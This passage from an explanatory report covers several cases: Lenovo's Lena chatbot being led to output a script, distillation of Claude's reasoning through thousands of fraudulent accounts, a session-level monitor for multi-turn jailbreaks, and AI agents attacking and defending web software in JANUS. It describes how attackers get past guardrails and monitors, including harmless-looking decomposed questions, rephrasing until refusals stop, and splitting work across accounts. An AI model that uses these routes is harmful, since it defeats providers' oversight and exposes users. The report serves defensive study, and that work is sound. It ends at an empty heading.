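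The output control is the part most relevant to Lena, and for a web page it largely means encoding or sanitising the output. Monitoring the chatbot's answers for scripts could also be useful. Alerts would probably cause few false alarms, because a support chatbot that normally writes plain sentences should rarely produce a script. They could reveal attempts on other customers' chats or show that a recent software update had broken the encoding. But an alert that arrived after the agent had opened the conversation would be too late to protect the cookie.

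### A gap between layers or an old web flaw?

Lapienytė argues in *Lenovo's Lena bug is a warning signal of new threats by AI* that Lena revealed a new kind of problem, because the chatbot itself produced the malicious output at an attacker's request. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* takes the more conventional view that the underlying vulnerability is still the unsafe display of untrusted content, and that the model changes only how that content arrives.

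The conventional view fits the remedies better. A single change to the support console would have stopped the script, even if the WAF, the guardrails and the moderation system had shared no information. The failure was a coverage gap, because no layer was set up to check the model's answers for executable code.

The separation between layers may still explain why nobody noticed the flaw. The chatbot's developers could have expected the support console to display its answers safely, while the console's developers could have assumed that text from the company's own chatbot was already safe. Lenovo has not said publicly who was responsible for what.

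Knowing how the console displayed messages typed by customers would help establish the AI's role in the failure. If it encoded those messages but not Lena's answers, Lenovo's developers had applied the standard remedy but wrongly exempted the model, which would make the AI central. If it encoded neither, an attacker could have typed the script straight into the chat, and the chatbot was incidental. The Cybernews report does not mention testing this. The researchers' decision to go through the model is weak evidence that customer messages were encoded, though they were studying the chatbot and may not have tried anything else.

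## Copying an AI model through thousands of accounts

One check in the support console would have stopped the script in Lenovo's chatbot. Covert copying of an AI model is harder to stop because each request can look like ordinary use, and the evidence appears only when someone compares many accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI labs of copying its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

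### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many prompts, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. The weaker model can gain much of the stronger one's skill at a fraction of the cost. AI labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised distillation from the "adversarial" kind and notes that limits are hard to set because the technique has both legitimate and harmful uses.

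A model's reasoning, the working it writes before it answers, is especially useful as training material. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's defences, describes one of the company's tests. A model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, compared with 71.8% when trained only on summaries of the reasoning.

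Distillation is hard to recognise from a single request. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business customer might write that, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

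### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude across the three campaigns.

| Lab | Exchanges | Main targets | Clues that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
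| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted the lab's product plans |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs bought access from proxy services, which resell it through networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it, much as new accounts replaced banned ones on Kuaishou.

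Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A large group of supposedly separate customers switching together suggests a common operator.

Anthropic said it had identified each lab with high confidence, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. But its post does not include the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with these labs and campaigns for tighter export controls on chips. None of the three labs had publicly responded when TechInformed reported the accusations.

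### How many requests per account?

The February totals average about 667 exchanges per account (16 million ÷ 24,000). Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, so the daily rate is unknown. If they lasted 90 days, each account averaged about seven exchanges a day.

A later case allows a better estimate. Euronext (2026) carried a report on Anthropic's letter to two US senators, which accused operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba of a larger campaign. In the 45 days from 22 April to 5 June 2026, the alleged campaign produced more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day. A programmer could easily send an AI model that many requests in a working day, but together the accounts sent about 640,000 a day, more than seven every second.

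An average can also hide heavy users. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If it used 500, each would have averaged 6,800 exchanges, roughly 12 times the average for the other two labs' accounts.

Use of the Alibaba accounts could have been similarly uneven. If 1,000 of the 25,000 accounts sent half the requests, they would average 320 a day and the other 24,000 only 13, but the overall average would still be 26. A limit of 100 requests a day would restrict only the heavy accounts. But the operators could shift the excess to the lighter accounts, which would need to send only about 23 a day each to restore the original total.

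A rate limit therefore mainly determines how many accounts a campaign needs. A campaign that sends 640,000 requests a day needs 6,400 accounts if each is limited to 100 requests a day, and 25,600 if the limit is 25. A lower limit helps if accounts are expensive to obtain, but a limit of 25 would also frustrate many honest customers.

### What each check sees

Suppose that an account in such a campaign sends 26 well-formed requests for help with coding, and that its payment goes through.

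| Check | What it sees | Why the account may pass |
|---|---|---|
| Network filter, such as a WAF | Address and format of each request | The requests are valid and may arrive through a cloud platform |
| Content check | Prompt and answer | Help with coding breaks no content rule |
| Per-account rate limit | Number of requests from the account | 26 a day is ordinary |
| Payment or identity check | Payment method, name, any documents | The payer may be a reseller who is not the real user |

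A content check can detect some campaigns, particularly those that try to extract hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes one that began in early July 2026. The operators manipulated their conversations with the model so that it reproduced its protected reasoning, without breaking encryption or entering a database. A network filter would have had little to detect. Ordinary questions and answers can also train a model, and they contain much less evidence for a content check to detect.

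This is a weak-signal gap, so the provider needs to combine evidence from many accounts.

### Linking the accounts

A provider links accounts by looking for things they share, such as a payment card, a network address, active hours or prompt structure. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares an address with C, software can group all three and examine their combined traffic. A group of 400 accounts that each send 26 requests a day would send 10,400 in total. If most of those requests were variations on one prompt, the group would look very different from 400 unrelated customers.

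Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggested that someone was spreading the work across them. Risk scores usually assess one account or event at a time, but this evidence appears only when accounts are compared. A chatbot's memory of one conversation would not reveal it either, because the related requests may come from users who appear unconnected.

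One shared signal is rarely enough to group accounts together. Thousands of strangers may use the same VPN, a service that hides a customer's network address behind its own, and a rule that relied on the address alone would put them all in one group. Requiring several shared signals helps, but the signals are less independent than they look, because colleagues may share an office network, a company card and a prompt that one of them wrote for the whole team.

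Proxy networks make it even harder to group the accounts. If only a tenth of a network's traffic came from a lab, the group as a whole might look like a varied set of customers. The provider would have to find the repeated prompts inside the group and decide whether to ban only the accounts that sent them or the entire network.

Sometimes the evidence is also divided between companies. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, notes that some of the requests came through cloud providers and through aggregators that automatically obscure details about the user. A cloud provider might then know who paid while the model's developer saw only the prompts. In that case, Anthropic could not find out who paid by joining its own security and payment records.

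### What the companies deployed

In February Anthropic listed its defences against copying: classifiers that flag suspicious prompts, tools that detect coordination across accounts, and stricter checks on the educational, research and startup programmes that fraudsters often exploited. It also began sharing technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities.

By October the company was concentrating on what an account could extract. 许 describes three measures:

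- API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit Claude's record of the earlier conversation on certain models, which blocks one way of extracting reasoning.
- A two-stage classifier looks for extraction attempts and wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests.
- Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and customers pay for requests that the classifier blocks.

Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began. It says it gave up "meaningful" revenue by refusing the distillers' traffic. Providers have a commercial incentive to do nothing, because distillers are paying customers.

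Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) puts the reduction in harvested data at around 90 to 99%, based on early evidence. The company can only measure extraction it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller. An attacker who loses 90% of the data may also lose less than 90% of the benefit. In Anthropic's own test, replacing full reasoning with summaries lowered the copied model's performance by only 8.6 percentage points.

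The restriction on editing works even if the provider does not know which accounts belong together, so it is less intrusive than linking accounts. But it protects only the reasoning. The provider cannot withhold the answers, because customers pay for them, and linking accounts is still one of the few ways to notice someone collecting answers in bulk.

OpenAI uses machine learning and human review to look for users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data, according to Semafor. Google's threat intelligence team has reported a rise in attempts to distil its Gemini models, as Just Security notes. Before these measures, in 2024, Microsoft researchers had already seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other software use its models.

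### The US advisory of September 2026

The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It said they had taken billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It called distillation the core of their development strategy and said they spread requests across providers to avoid "single-point detection".

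The advisory's lists of distilled models contain some doubtful entries. DeepSeek's list covers late 2024 to mid-2025 but includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. The models Moonshot allegedly distilled include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download and adapt. These problems do not disprove the broader accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the lists as evidence that a particular model was distilled.

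The agencies recommended that AI companies look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for subscriptions used far more than one person would normally need. They also wanted companies to compare activity across model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators, which is account linking on a larger scale.

Their most contentious recommendation was to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. The policy could also fail against actual distillers, because the advisory says the Chinese companies test the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures. Ordinary customers are much less likely to run such tests. An innocent customer who is visibly blocked at least has a decision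 to appeal against.

### Is it theft?

Distillation is common and not itself illegal. Anthropic accuses the labs of using fraudulent accounts and violating its terms of service and regional restrictions. Osmonbekov (2026) points out that current US export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Fortune (2026) asks where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. The answer depends partly on how a lab obtained access. Using false identities to get around a ban is easier to condemn than training on answers from an openly purchased account, even if the provider's terms prohibit both.

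Chinese officials reject the accusations. When the White House made similar claims in April 2026, the Chinese embassy called them "pure slander", PC Gamer reported in *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the September advisory as an attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, The Next Web reported.

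### The cost to legitimate users

Account linking can harm people who have nothing to do with distillation. A legitimate reseller may manage hundreds of accounts from the same servers and pay for them with one card. Privacy-conscious users may share a VPN address with strangers and give the provider little personal information, so they have less evidence to show they did nothing wrong.

Even a low error rate could affect many legitimate accounts. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and its linking software catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 22,500 distillers' accounts and nearly 50,000 legitimate ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged accounts would be legitimate. Anthropic's figure of under 0.1% applies to its classifier for extraction attempts. The company does not appear to have published an error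 rate for account linking.

A provider could ask flagged customers for proof of identity instead of banning them. This would suit most businesses, including honest resellers, but it would force privacy-conscious users to hand over information they had chosen to withhold.

Linking accounts also requires the provider to keep and compare data about all its users, because it cannot know in advance which accounts are connected. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers by examining request metadata, and the same method could identify a journalist or whistleblower who had opened an account under another name. Sharing indicators between companies makes distributed campaigns easier to find, but one provider's mistaken link could then lock a customer out of several services.

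## Scoring risk across a whole conversation

Anthropic found the distillation campaigns against Claude by comparing many accounts. The same problem can occur on a smaller scale within one conversation, when a user gets a prohibited answer by asking a series of questions that each look acceptable. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) calls this Conversational Risk Accumulation (CRA).

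Many guardrails check one turn at a time, meaning one user message and the model's reply. The CRA framework, which Mishra and colleagues first posted in April 2026, adds a monitor that scores the risk of the whole conversation. In the researchers' own tests, the framework's formula did little better than guessing. A small neural network that used the same signals did much better, though mostly on artificial conversations.

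### Judging a turn and judging a session

A turn-level guardrail scores each turn by itself and acts if the score reaches a threshold. A session-level monitor also uses the earlier turns and has its own threshold. Mishra and colleagues count a conversation as CRA if the conversation as a whole breaks a policy, every turn scores below the turn threshold, and a score based on the history reaches the session threshold. For instance, a user might ask for a restricted procedure one harmless-looking step at a time, or keep rephrasing a request until the model stops refusing.

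Averaging the turn scores does not solve the problem because, as Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation*, an average can never exceed the highest score. If every turn is below the threshold, the average is too. Corll's alternative starts with the highest score and adds as much as 0.45, depending on the share of turns that look suspicious. With this method, four turns that each score 0.5 produce 0.95, which is above Corll's threshold of 0.7.

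This method still needs some turns to look suspicious. It found none of the attacks in two datasets where the wording was innocuous throughout. The CRA framework instead checks for changes over the conversation that can't be seen in any single turn.

### Three signals and one score

The monitor receives the user's messages, the model's replies and, where available, records of the tools the model used. At each turn *t* it calculates three signals.

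*Semantic drift*, *S*₁, measures how far the conversation has moved from the user's stated purpose. Software converts the purpose and a summary of the conversation so far into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning. If these are *e*₀ and *eₜ*, then

*S*₁(*t*) = 1 − cos(*e*₀, *eₜ*)

This is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

*Information accumulation*, *S*₂, measures how complete a picture the model's replies have given of each person, organisation or place *k*. Every disclosed detail adds a weight, from 0.05 for public information to 0.35 for restricted information:

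*S*₂(*t*) = Σ *wₖaₖ*² ÷ Σ *Wₖ*

Here *wₖ* is the weight disclosed so far, *Wₖ* is what that weight would be if the model had disclosed every detail on a fixed list, and *aₖ* is the fraction of the list it has disclosed. Because of the square, a single detail counts for little and a nearly complete profile counts for a lot.

The *compliance gradient*, *S*₃, measures whether the model is refusing less often. The software identifies refusals with a word list and fits a straight line through the results for the last six turns. *S*₃ is positive when refusals are becoming less frequent.

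The monitor puts the signals on a common scale from 0 to 1 and adds them, with these default weights:

CRA(*t*) = 0.35 × *S*₁(*t*)/2 + 0.45 × *S*₂(*t*) + 0.20 × *σ*(*κS*₃(*t*))

The function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *κ* sets how sharply that value changes. If refusals are steady, *S*₃ is 0 and *σ* is 0.5, so this term adds 0.10 to the risk score even when the conversation is harmless.

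The formula has no general rule for giving older turns less weight. They affect drift only through the summary, and the compliance gradient drops them after six turns. Information accumulation keeps every disclosure at full weight, although Mishra and colleagues suggest gradually reducing the weight of old details in very long sessions.

### A harmless example

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant for help choosing a birthday cake for a colleague, Ana. The monitor lists five details about a person, all equally sensitive: team, office, working days, arrival time and phone number. The assistant does not refuse any request. The turn threshold is 0.50, and the session threshold is 0.45, the framework's default for a warning. The scores in this example are invented.

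| Turn | Assistant reveals Ana's | Turn score | *S*₁ | *S*₂ | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.12 |
| 2 | Office | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.064 | 0.18 |
| 3 | Working days | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.216 | 0.28 |
| 4 | Arrival time | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.512 | 0.45 |

With equal weights and one person, *S*₂ is the disclosed fraction cubed, or (4/5)³ = 0.512 at turn 4. The score is then 0.35 × 0.35 + 0.45 × 0.512 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.453, just over the session threshold, although no turn came near 0.50. The assistant has told one employee when and where to find another. That would matter if the person asking were a stalker, but the score would be the same if they were bringing a cake.

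### From a score to a decision

The monitor runs beside the existing guardrails and doesn't change their decisions, so a message that a turn-level guardrail denies stays denied. If the guardrail allows the message but the session score has reached its threshold, the service can respond in stages. Mishra and colleagues recommend first warning the user and asking what they want, and that question would be enough for Ana's colleague. They then recommend requiring confirmation or proof of identity, followed by switching to a stricter model. The service ends the conversation only if the risk persists.

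The score at turn *t* depends on the reply at turn *t*, so a service can use the score to withhold that reply only if it delays the reply until the score is ready. If the service sends the reply without waiting, the monitor can run in the background and affect only the next turn.

Mishra and colleagues also sketch uses in company document search, AI agents and tutoring. A tutor could watch for a student who starts by asking for hints and ends up with full solutions. They describe these uses as hypotheses and have not tested any in practice.

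### How well it detected attacks

The main test set, CRA-Bench, contains 1,200 artificial eight-turn conversations, half of them attacks and half harmless conversations on the same topics. A detector might simply learn the templates behind these conversations, so Mishra and colleagues made a second version in which GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the templates.

They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. To measure false alarms, they set each threshold to catch 90% of attacks in separate validation data.

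| Detector | AUROC, original | False alarms, original | AUROC, paraphrased | False alarms, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRA formula | 0.598 | 66.7% | 0.569 | 72.5% |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.8% | 0.829 | 42.5% |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.919 | 29.2% | 0.919 | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole transcript | 1.000 | 0% | 1.000 | 0% |

The formula failed mainly on attacks that gather information about a person. The software recognised more names in the harmless counterparts, which discussed famous people such as Marie Curie, than in the attacks, which used fictional targets.

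CRA-Net is a small neural network whose inputs are the three signals and five other measurements, including the length of each reply and the score from any existing turn-level filter. It scored lower on the paraphrased version, which suggests that it had partly memorised the templates. CRA-Net DA is a variant whose training discourages it from recognising particular kinds of attack, and paraphrasing did not reduce its AUROC.

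New kinds of attack remain a serious weakness for CRA-Net DA. When Mishra and colleagues trained it on four kinds and tested it on a fifth, its AUROC averaged 0.647. For prohibited requests split into harmless-looking questions, the attack that motivates the framework, its AUROC was 0.259, much worse than guessing. The researchers therefore do not present the network as a general guardrail.

They also tested on 750 attacks from a dataset introduced in *CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which they describe as human-written, and 222 harmless chats of the same length. CRA-Net DA scored 0.929, but Qwen3Guard, an existing guardrail model that read the full transcript, scored 0.997. Good ranking did not guarantee accurate flagging. With the threshold from the artificial data, the basic CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of these attacks. A threshold low enough for CRA-Net DA to catch 90% would have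 wrongly flagged 15.3% of the harmless chats.

### False alarms on ordinary conversations

In Mishra and colleagues' most favourable result, CRA-Net DA caught every attack in a CRA-Bench test and flagged none of 1,000 ordinary chats from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. But the researchers chose the threshold using these same chats, so the lack of false alarms does not show how the network would perform on new ones.

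The result is also sensitive to small changes in the threshold. At a threshold of 0.476 the network flagged all 1,000 harmless chats, and at 0.492 it flagged none, so their scores all lay within a range of 0.016. The paper reports that the network caught 90% of attacks at the lower threshold and 100% at the higher one. Raising a threshold cannot catch more of the same attacks, so the 90% may be the target rather than a measurement. The paper also gives two different false-alarm rates for another setting, 0% in the text and 60% in the table.

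Mishra and colleagues have also not tested customer logs, and ShareGPT is an imperfect substitute for them. They removed chats with unsafe keywords, which probably excluded some harmless discussions of medicine or security. Support desk customers routinely discuss names, addresses and account numbers, so information accumulation might rise in almost every conversation.

Corll's false-alarm figure is more convincing because it comes from data that was not used in the tuning. The method wrongly flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations, nearly all of them real chats from the public WildChat collection. It caught 90.8% of 588 attacks, but Corll assembled most of these from individual suspicious sentences.

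As with payment fraud, even a false-positive rate of about 1% can be a problem when the target is rare. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that harassment made up 0.88% of sampled production traffic. At that rate, a monitor that caught 90% of the harassment and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise more false alarms than correct ones.

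### Delay before detection

On the original CRA-Bench, CRA-Net first raised an alarm with an average of 1.83 turns left in the conversation, or at about the sixth of eight turns. CRA-Net DA raised its first alarm earlier, with an average of 3.65 turns left, but raised many more false alarms. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper elsewhere defines the same measure from the start of the attack rather than the end of the conversation.

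The compliance gradient is slow by design. Mishra and colleagues calculate that it needs at least six turns after refusals begin to decline, so it could contribute little to their test on three-turn conversations.

The framework has no clear advantage in computing time either. Calculating the signals took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation and 1.7 seconds per turn in a 128-turn one. Llama Guard 3, another guardrail model, processed an entire eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds, but it was much less accurate than CRA-Net on the CoSafe attacks, with an AUROC of 0.695.

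### Does the history help?

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of session-level judgement. Its monitor extracts facts from each turn, such as whether the user stated a harmful aim and whether the model gave detailed help. Some rules look for a forbidden combination of facts within one turn, and others link two consecutive turns. Li and colleagues ran both sets of rules on the same facts, so any difference came from the links between turns. Across 10,075 dialogues, adding the cross-turn rules caught 381 more attacks and caused 20 more false alarms. Only 25 of the 381 additional attacks were in the Chinese dataset.

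Giving a guardrail more conversation history can make it worse at catching attacks. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3 with and without the earlier turns, at thresholds that blocked 5% of harmless conversations. More attacks got through with the history in nine of twelve comparisons. In one, the share that got through rose from 22.6% to 60.6%. The model may have used the extra text poorly, or harmless early turns may have made the later ones look safer.

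Zhang and colleagues' own system stops a conversation as soon as its risk score crosses a threshold, which they set using known attacks. In the tests that scored the model's replies, it let through between 3.4% and 12.5% of artificial attacks at the same 5% rate. With human-written attacks and real WildChat conversations, it let through 19.8% of attacks on an ordinary model and 47.2% of attacks on one instructed to comply more readily. As with CRA-Net, the results on artificial conversations were too optimistic.

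A commercial system can use context without keeping a running score. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a lightweight check of Claude's internal activity that screens all traffic. The check sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation. Anthropic says this adds about 1% more computation.

### What a session score misses and what it keeps

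The CRA score covers one conversation, so a user can reset it by starting a new one. It also misses a task split across accounts, as in the distillation campaigns, or across competing services. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reports better detection when a provider keeps each user's most suspicious prompts, but the benchmark assumes the provider can trace every prompt to the right person. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that splitting one attacker's history can hide an attack, while merging unrelated users' histories can make harmless requests look like an attack.

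The monitor stores relatively little for a short chat: a vector for the original purpose, a record of refusals and the details disclosed so far. Those details are the main privacy problem, because to detect that an assistant has revealed too much about Ana, the monitor has to keep its own profile of her, even though she never took part in the conversation.

Keeping such records across sessions would increase the risk. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tested six memory systems for AI agents and found that each could lead an agent to combine facts from separate sessions into a sensitive conclusion the user had never stated. A guardrail's memory differs from an agent's, but it could hold the same facts.

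A risk score can also stay raised after the suspicious behaviour stops. If Ana's colleague went back to discussing cakes and drift returned to 0.1, the score would fall only to 0.35, nearly three times its starting value, because the disclosed details still count. Heavy but honest use can raise scores too. In simulations for *Let Them Steal* (2026), a defence against model copying, the most demanding legitimate users reached a suspicion score of 0.57 at the 95th percentile, just below the threshold of 0.6.

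A longer memory does not necessarily help a system catch more attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) varied how quickly suspicion faded in a system that monitors security logs. Raising the half-life of suspicion from 1 hour to 24 increased false alarms from 9.7 to 120 a day and reduced the share of attacks among the top-ranked alerts. The researchers recommend a separate detector for slow attacks instead of a longer memory for everyone. Conversations may behave differently from security logs, but a service that keeps scores between sessions should at least let them expire and let users challenge them.

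## JANUS: coordinating web defences at the gateway, application and system

A session monitor needs several messages to recognise an attack, but many attacks on web software take a single request. Several layers handle that request in turn, and any of them could stop it. *JANUS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes rules for three of these layers together: the gateway, where a WAF inspects requests; the application; and the operating system it runs on. In tests on 16 vulnerable installations of web software, 6.2% of attacks got past JANUS's rules, compared with 18.8% for the best of five existing defences.

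JANUS, which came out in October 2026, coordinates the layers in advance. Once the rules are in place, each layer works alone and passes no score or warning to the others.

### Turning data back into objects

A running program keeps its data as objects, such as a calendar entry with a date and a title. Each object has a type, which determines what it can do. To save an object or send it elsewhere, the program converts it into text or bytes. Deserialization turns the text or bytes back into an object.

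This becomes dangerous when the program lets untrusted data choose the types. An attacker can then name types that the programmers never expected, and rebuilding them can trigger a chain of calls to the program's own functions. In the worst case, the chain lets the attacker run commands on the server. Large applications contain code from many libraries, so one vulnerability often allows several chains, and a rule that blocks one may miss the others.

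| Layer | What its rules check | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Address, size and text of the request | The same data written in a different form |
| Application | Types and structure of the objects | Misuse of types that the application needs |
| System | Programs started, files written, outgoing connections | Harm that stays within what the application may do |

### How JANUS builds its rules

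JANUS needs a known attack, a copy of the service that it can reset after every test, and a set of normal-use tests. Two AI agents running on the same language model then take turns defending and attacking the copy.

1. The defending agent receives a summary of what the known attack did, such as starting a program or writing a file, and which controls could have prevented it.
2. It selects rules from a catalogue of eight controls, two at the gateway and three at each of the other layers. If a rule breaks a normal function, the agent narrows it or looks for a control at another layer that prevents the same harm.
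3. Ordinary software tests the complete set of rules. The set must stop every attack found so far, pass all 12 training tests of normal use, and add no more than 10% to the P95 response time, the time within which 95% of requests finish.
4. The attacking agent adapts templates from a reviewed catalogue to find a way through. It receives only what an outside attacker could observe, such as replies and their timing.
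5. A separate program checks whether each attack achieved its aim, for instance by looking for a marker file. An attack counts as a bypass only if it works both with and without the rules. Every bypass joins the collection of known attacks, and the defending agent revises its rules.

The process ends after two rounds without a new bypass, or when the templates or the budget run out. JANUS then freezes the rules, so no language model makes decisions about live traffic. The median run took an hour. Rules based on the original attack alone let through 21.9% of the test attacks, and up to eight rounds of revision reduced this to 6.2%.

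### Where the attack becomes visible

One run involved Jenkins, which companies use to build and test software automatically. Jenkins (2026) disclosed in September that a user could run code on the server by submitting settings containing objects that did not belong there.

JANUS first wrote a gateway rule that rejected any request containing the name of the object type in the known attack. The attacking agent got past the rule by writing the name in a different encoding, which Jenkins decoded into the same object. The defending agent then banned the type in Jenkins's own filter, which acts after decoding and so covers every way of writing the name. It kept a gateway rule as a lightweight first filter and restricted where Jenkins could write files. The attacking agent's next four attempts all failed.

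Yang and colleagues then tried four attacks that neither agent had seen. The complete set of rules stopped all four. The application rule could do so without the gateway's help, while the system rule could stop two and the gateway rule only one. One attack got past the system rule by writing to a folder that Jenkins needs for ordinary work.

This supports putting the decisive rule where the attack becomes visible. A defender has to anticipate every way of writing a dangerous type at the gateway, but has only one name to check after decoding. The gateway rule is still worth having because it can reject crude attempts before the application processes them.

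The official Jenkins patch also acts when the application rebuilds objects, but it stops a whole category of objects from appearing inside others, whereas JANUS banned the type used in the attack. This narrower scope is one reason to treat JANUS's rules as temporary protection until a patch is available.

A similar arrangement has worked on live traffic. In December 2025, companies had to respond quickly to React2Shell, a flaw in the web framework React that let attackers run code on servers. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* describes how the hosting company paid researchers to find ways past its firewall rules, and they found 20. Vercel updated the firewall and added a second rule inside customers' applications that blocked the code execution. That rule covers 96% of the company's traffic. Vercel still told customers that upgrading was the only true fix.

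### Missed attacks and broken functions

The benchmark has 16 deployments, each pairing an application with a known vulnerability. There are six applications, five in Java and one in PHP. For each deployment, an expert wrote five attacks with different aims, such as running commands, reading files or changing the application's data. Yang and colleagues trained JANUS on one attack and tested it on the other four only after its rules were final, for a total of 64 test attacks. They also held back four tests of normal functions for each deployment.

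JANUS was compared with five other defences. ModSecurity is a WAF, run here with the Core Rule Set. Datadog RASP and OpenRASP monitor sensitive operations inside the application. Tetragon enforces rules in the operating system. Kintsugi works in both the application and the operating system. Peng, Zhu and colleagues explain in *KINTSUGI* that the system compares an attack with normal requests to find the vulnerable piece of code. While a request runs that code, Kintsugi allows only the operations that normal requests have used there.

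In the table, an attack succeeds if it achieves any harmful effect the researchers monitored. A function fails if the application gives the wrong response or leaves its data in the wrong state. Delay is the increase in P95 response time for the part of the application under attack.

| Defence | Layer | Attacks that succeeded | Functions that failed | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModSecurity | Gateway | 55.0% | 11.7% | 3.2% |
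| Datadog RASP | Application | 48.4% | 3.1% | 9.9% |
| OpenRASP | Application | 50.0% | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| Tetragon | System | 18.8% | 18.8% | 4.6% |
| Kintsugi | Application and system | 20.3% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| JANUS | All three | 6.2% | 1.6% | 6.9% |

Among the single-layer tools, the two application tools broke few functions but missed about half the attacks. Tetragon stopped far more attacks but broke 12 of the 64 functions, because some features need to start programs, write files or connect to other machines. It rejected only 1.2% of legitimate requests, but that rate greatly understates the disruption because a server can accept a request and then fail to complete it.

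The comparison somewhat favours JANUS. Tetragon used one fixed policy for every application, and a tailored policy might have broken fewer functions. Kintsugi's scope excludes attacks that cause no unusual activity in the operating system, and some of the test attacks, such as those that change application data, may be of this kind.

JANUS also held up better when conditions changed. On the 12 deployments where the attacks could switch to another harmful effect, the attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 9.7% against JANUS and from 12.5% to 36.8% against Tetragon. Three AI attack tools not used in training each attacked every deployment. They broke through JANUS in 5 of 48 cases, or 10 when they could read its rules. The other defences that covered all the deployments failed in at least 17 cases, and in at least 23 when the tools could read their rules.

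JANUS let through four of the 64 attacks, on three deployments. On two of these deployments, it had used up its budget without finding rules that stopped a known bypass. One of those bypasses used a file write that overlapped with a required function of the application, so blocking the write would have broken that function.

### What each layer contributed

Yang and colleagues also switched off one layer at a time in the finished rules.

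| Layer switched off | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 6.2% |
| Application | 14.1% |
| Gateway | 20.3% |
| System | 31.2% |

Removing the application layer increased attack success the least on average, but this is consistent with the lesson from Jenkins. Six of the 16 deployments had no usable application control, and the whole increase came from the five Jenkins deployments. JANUS had let through only one of the 20 Jenkins attacks. Without the application layer, about six succeeded, raising the success rate on Jenkins from about 5% to 30%.

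Removing the system layer has a large effect because system rules act last, and they stopped 16 attacks that had already passed the gateway and application rules. Adding those 16 to the four that JANUS missed gives 20 of 64, or 31.2%. For these attacks, the first reliable warning sign was usually an attempt to start a program. The best place for the rule that stops an attack therefore depends on the attack and on which controls the application supports.

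### Counterfactual replay

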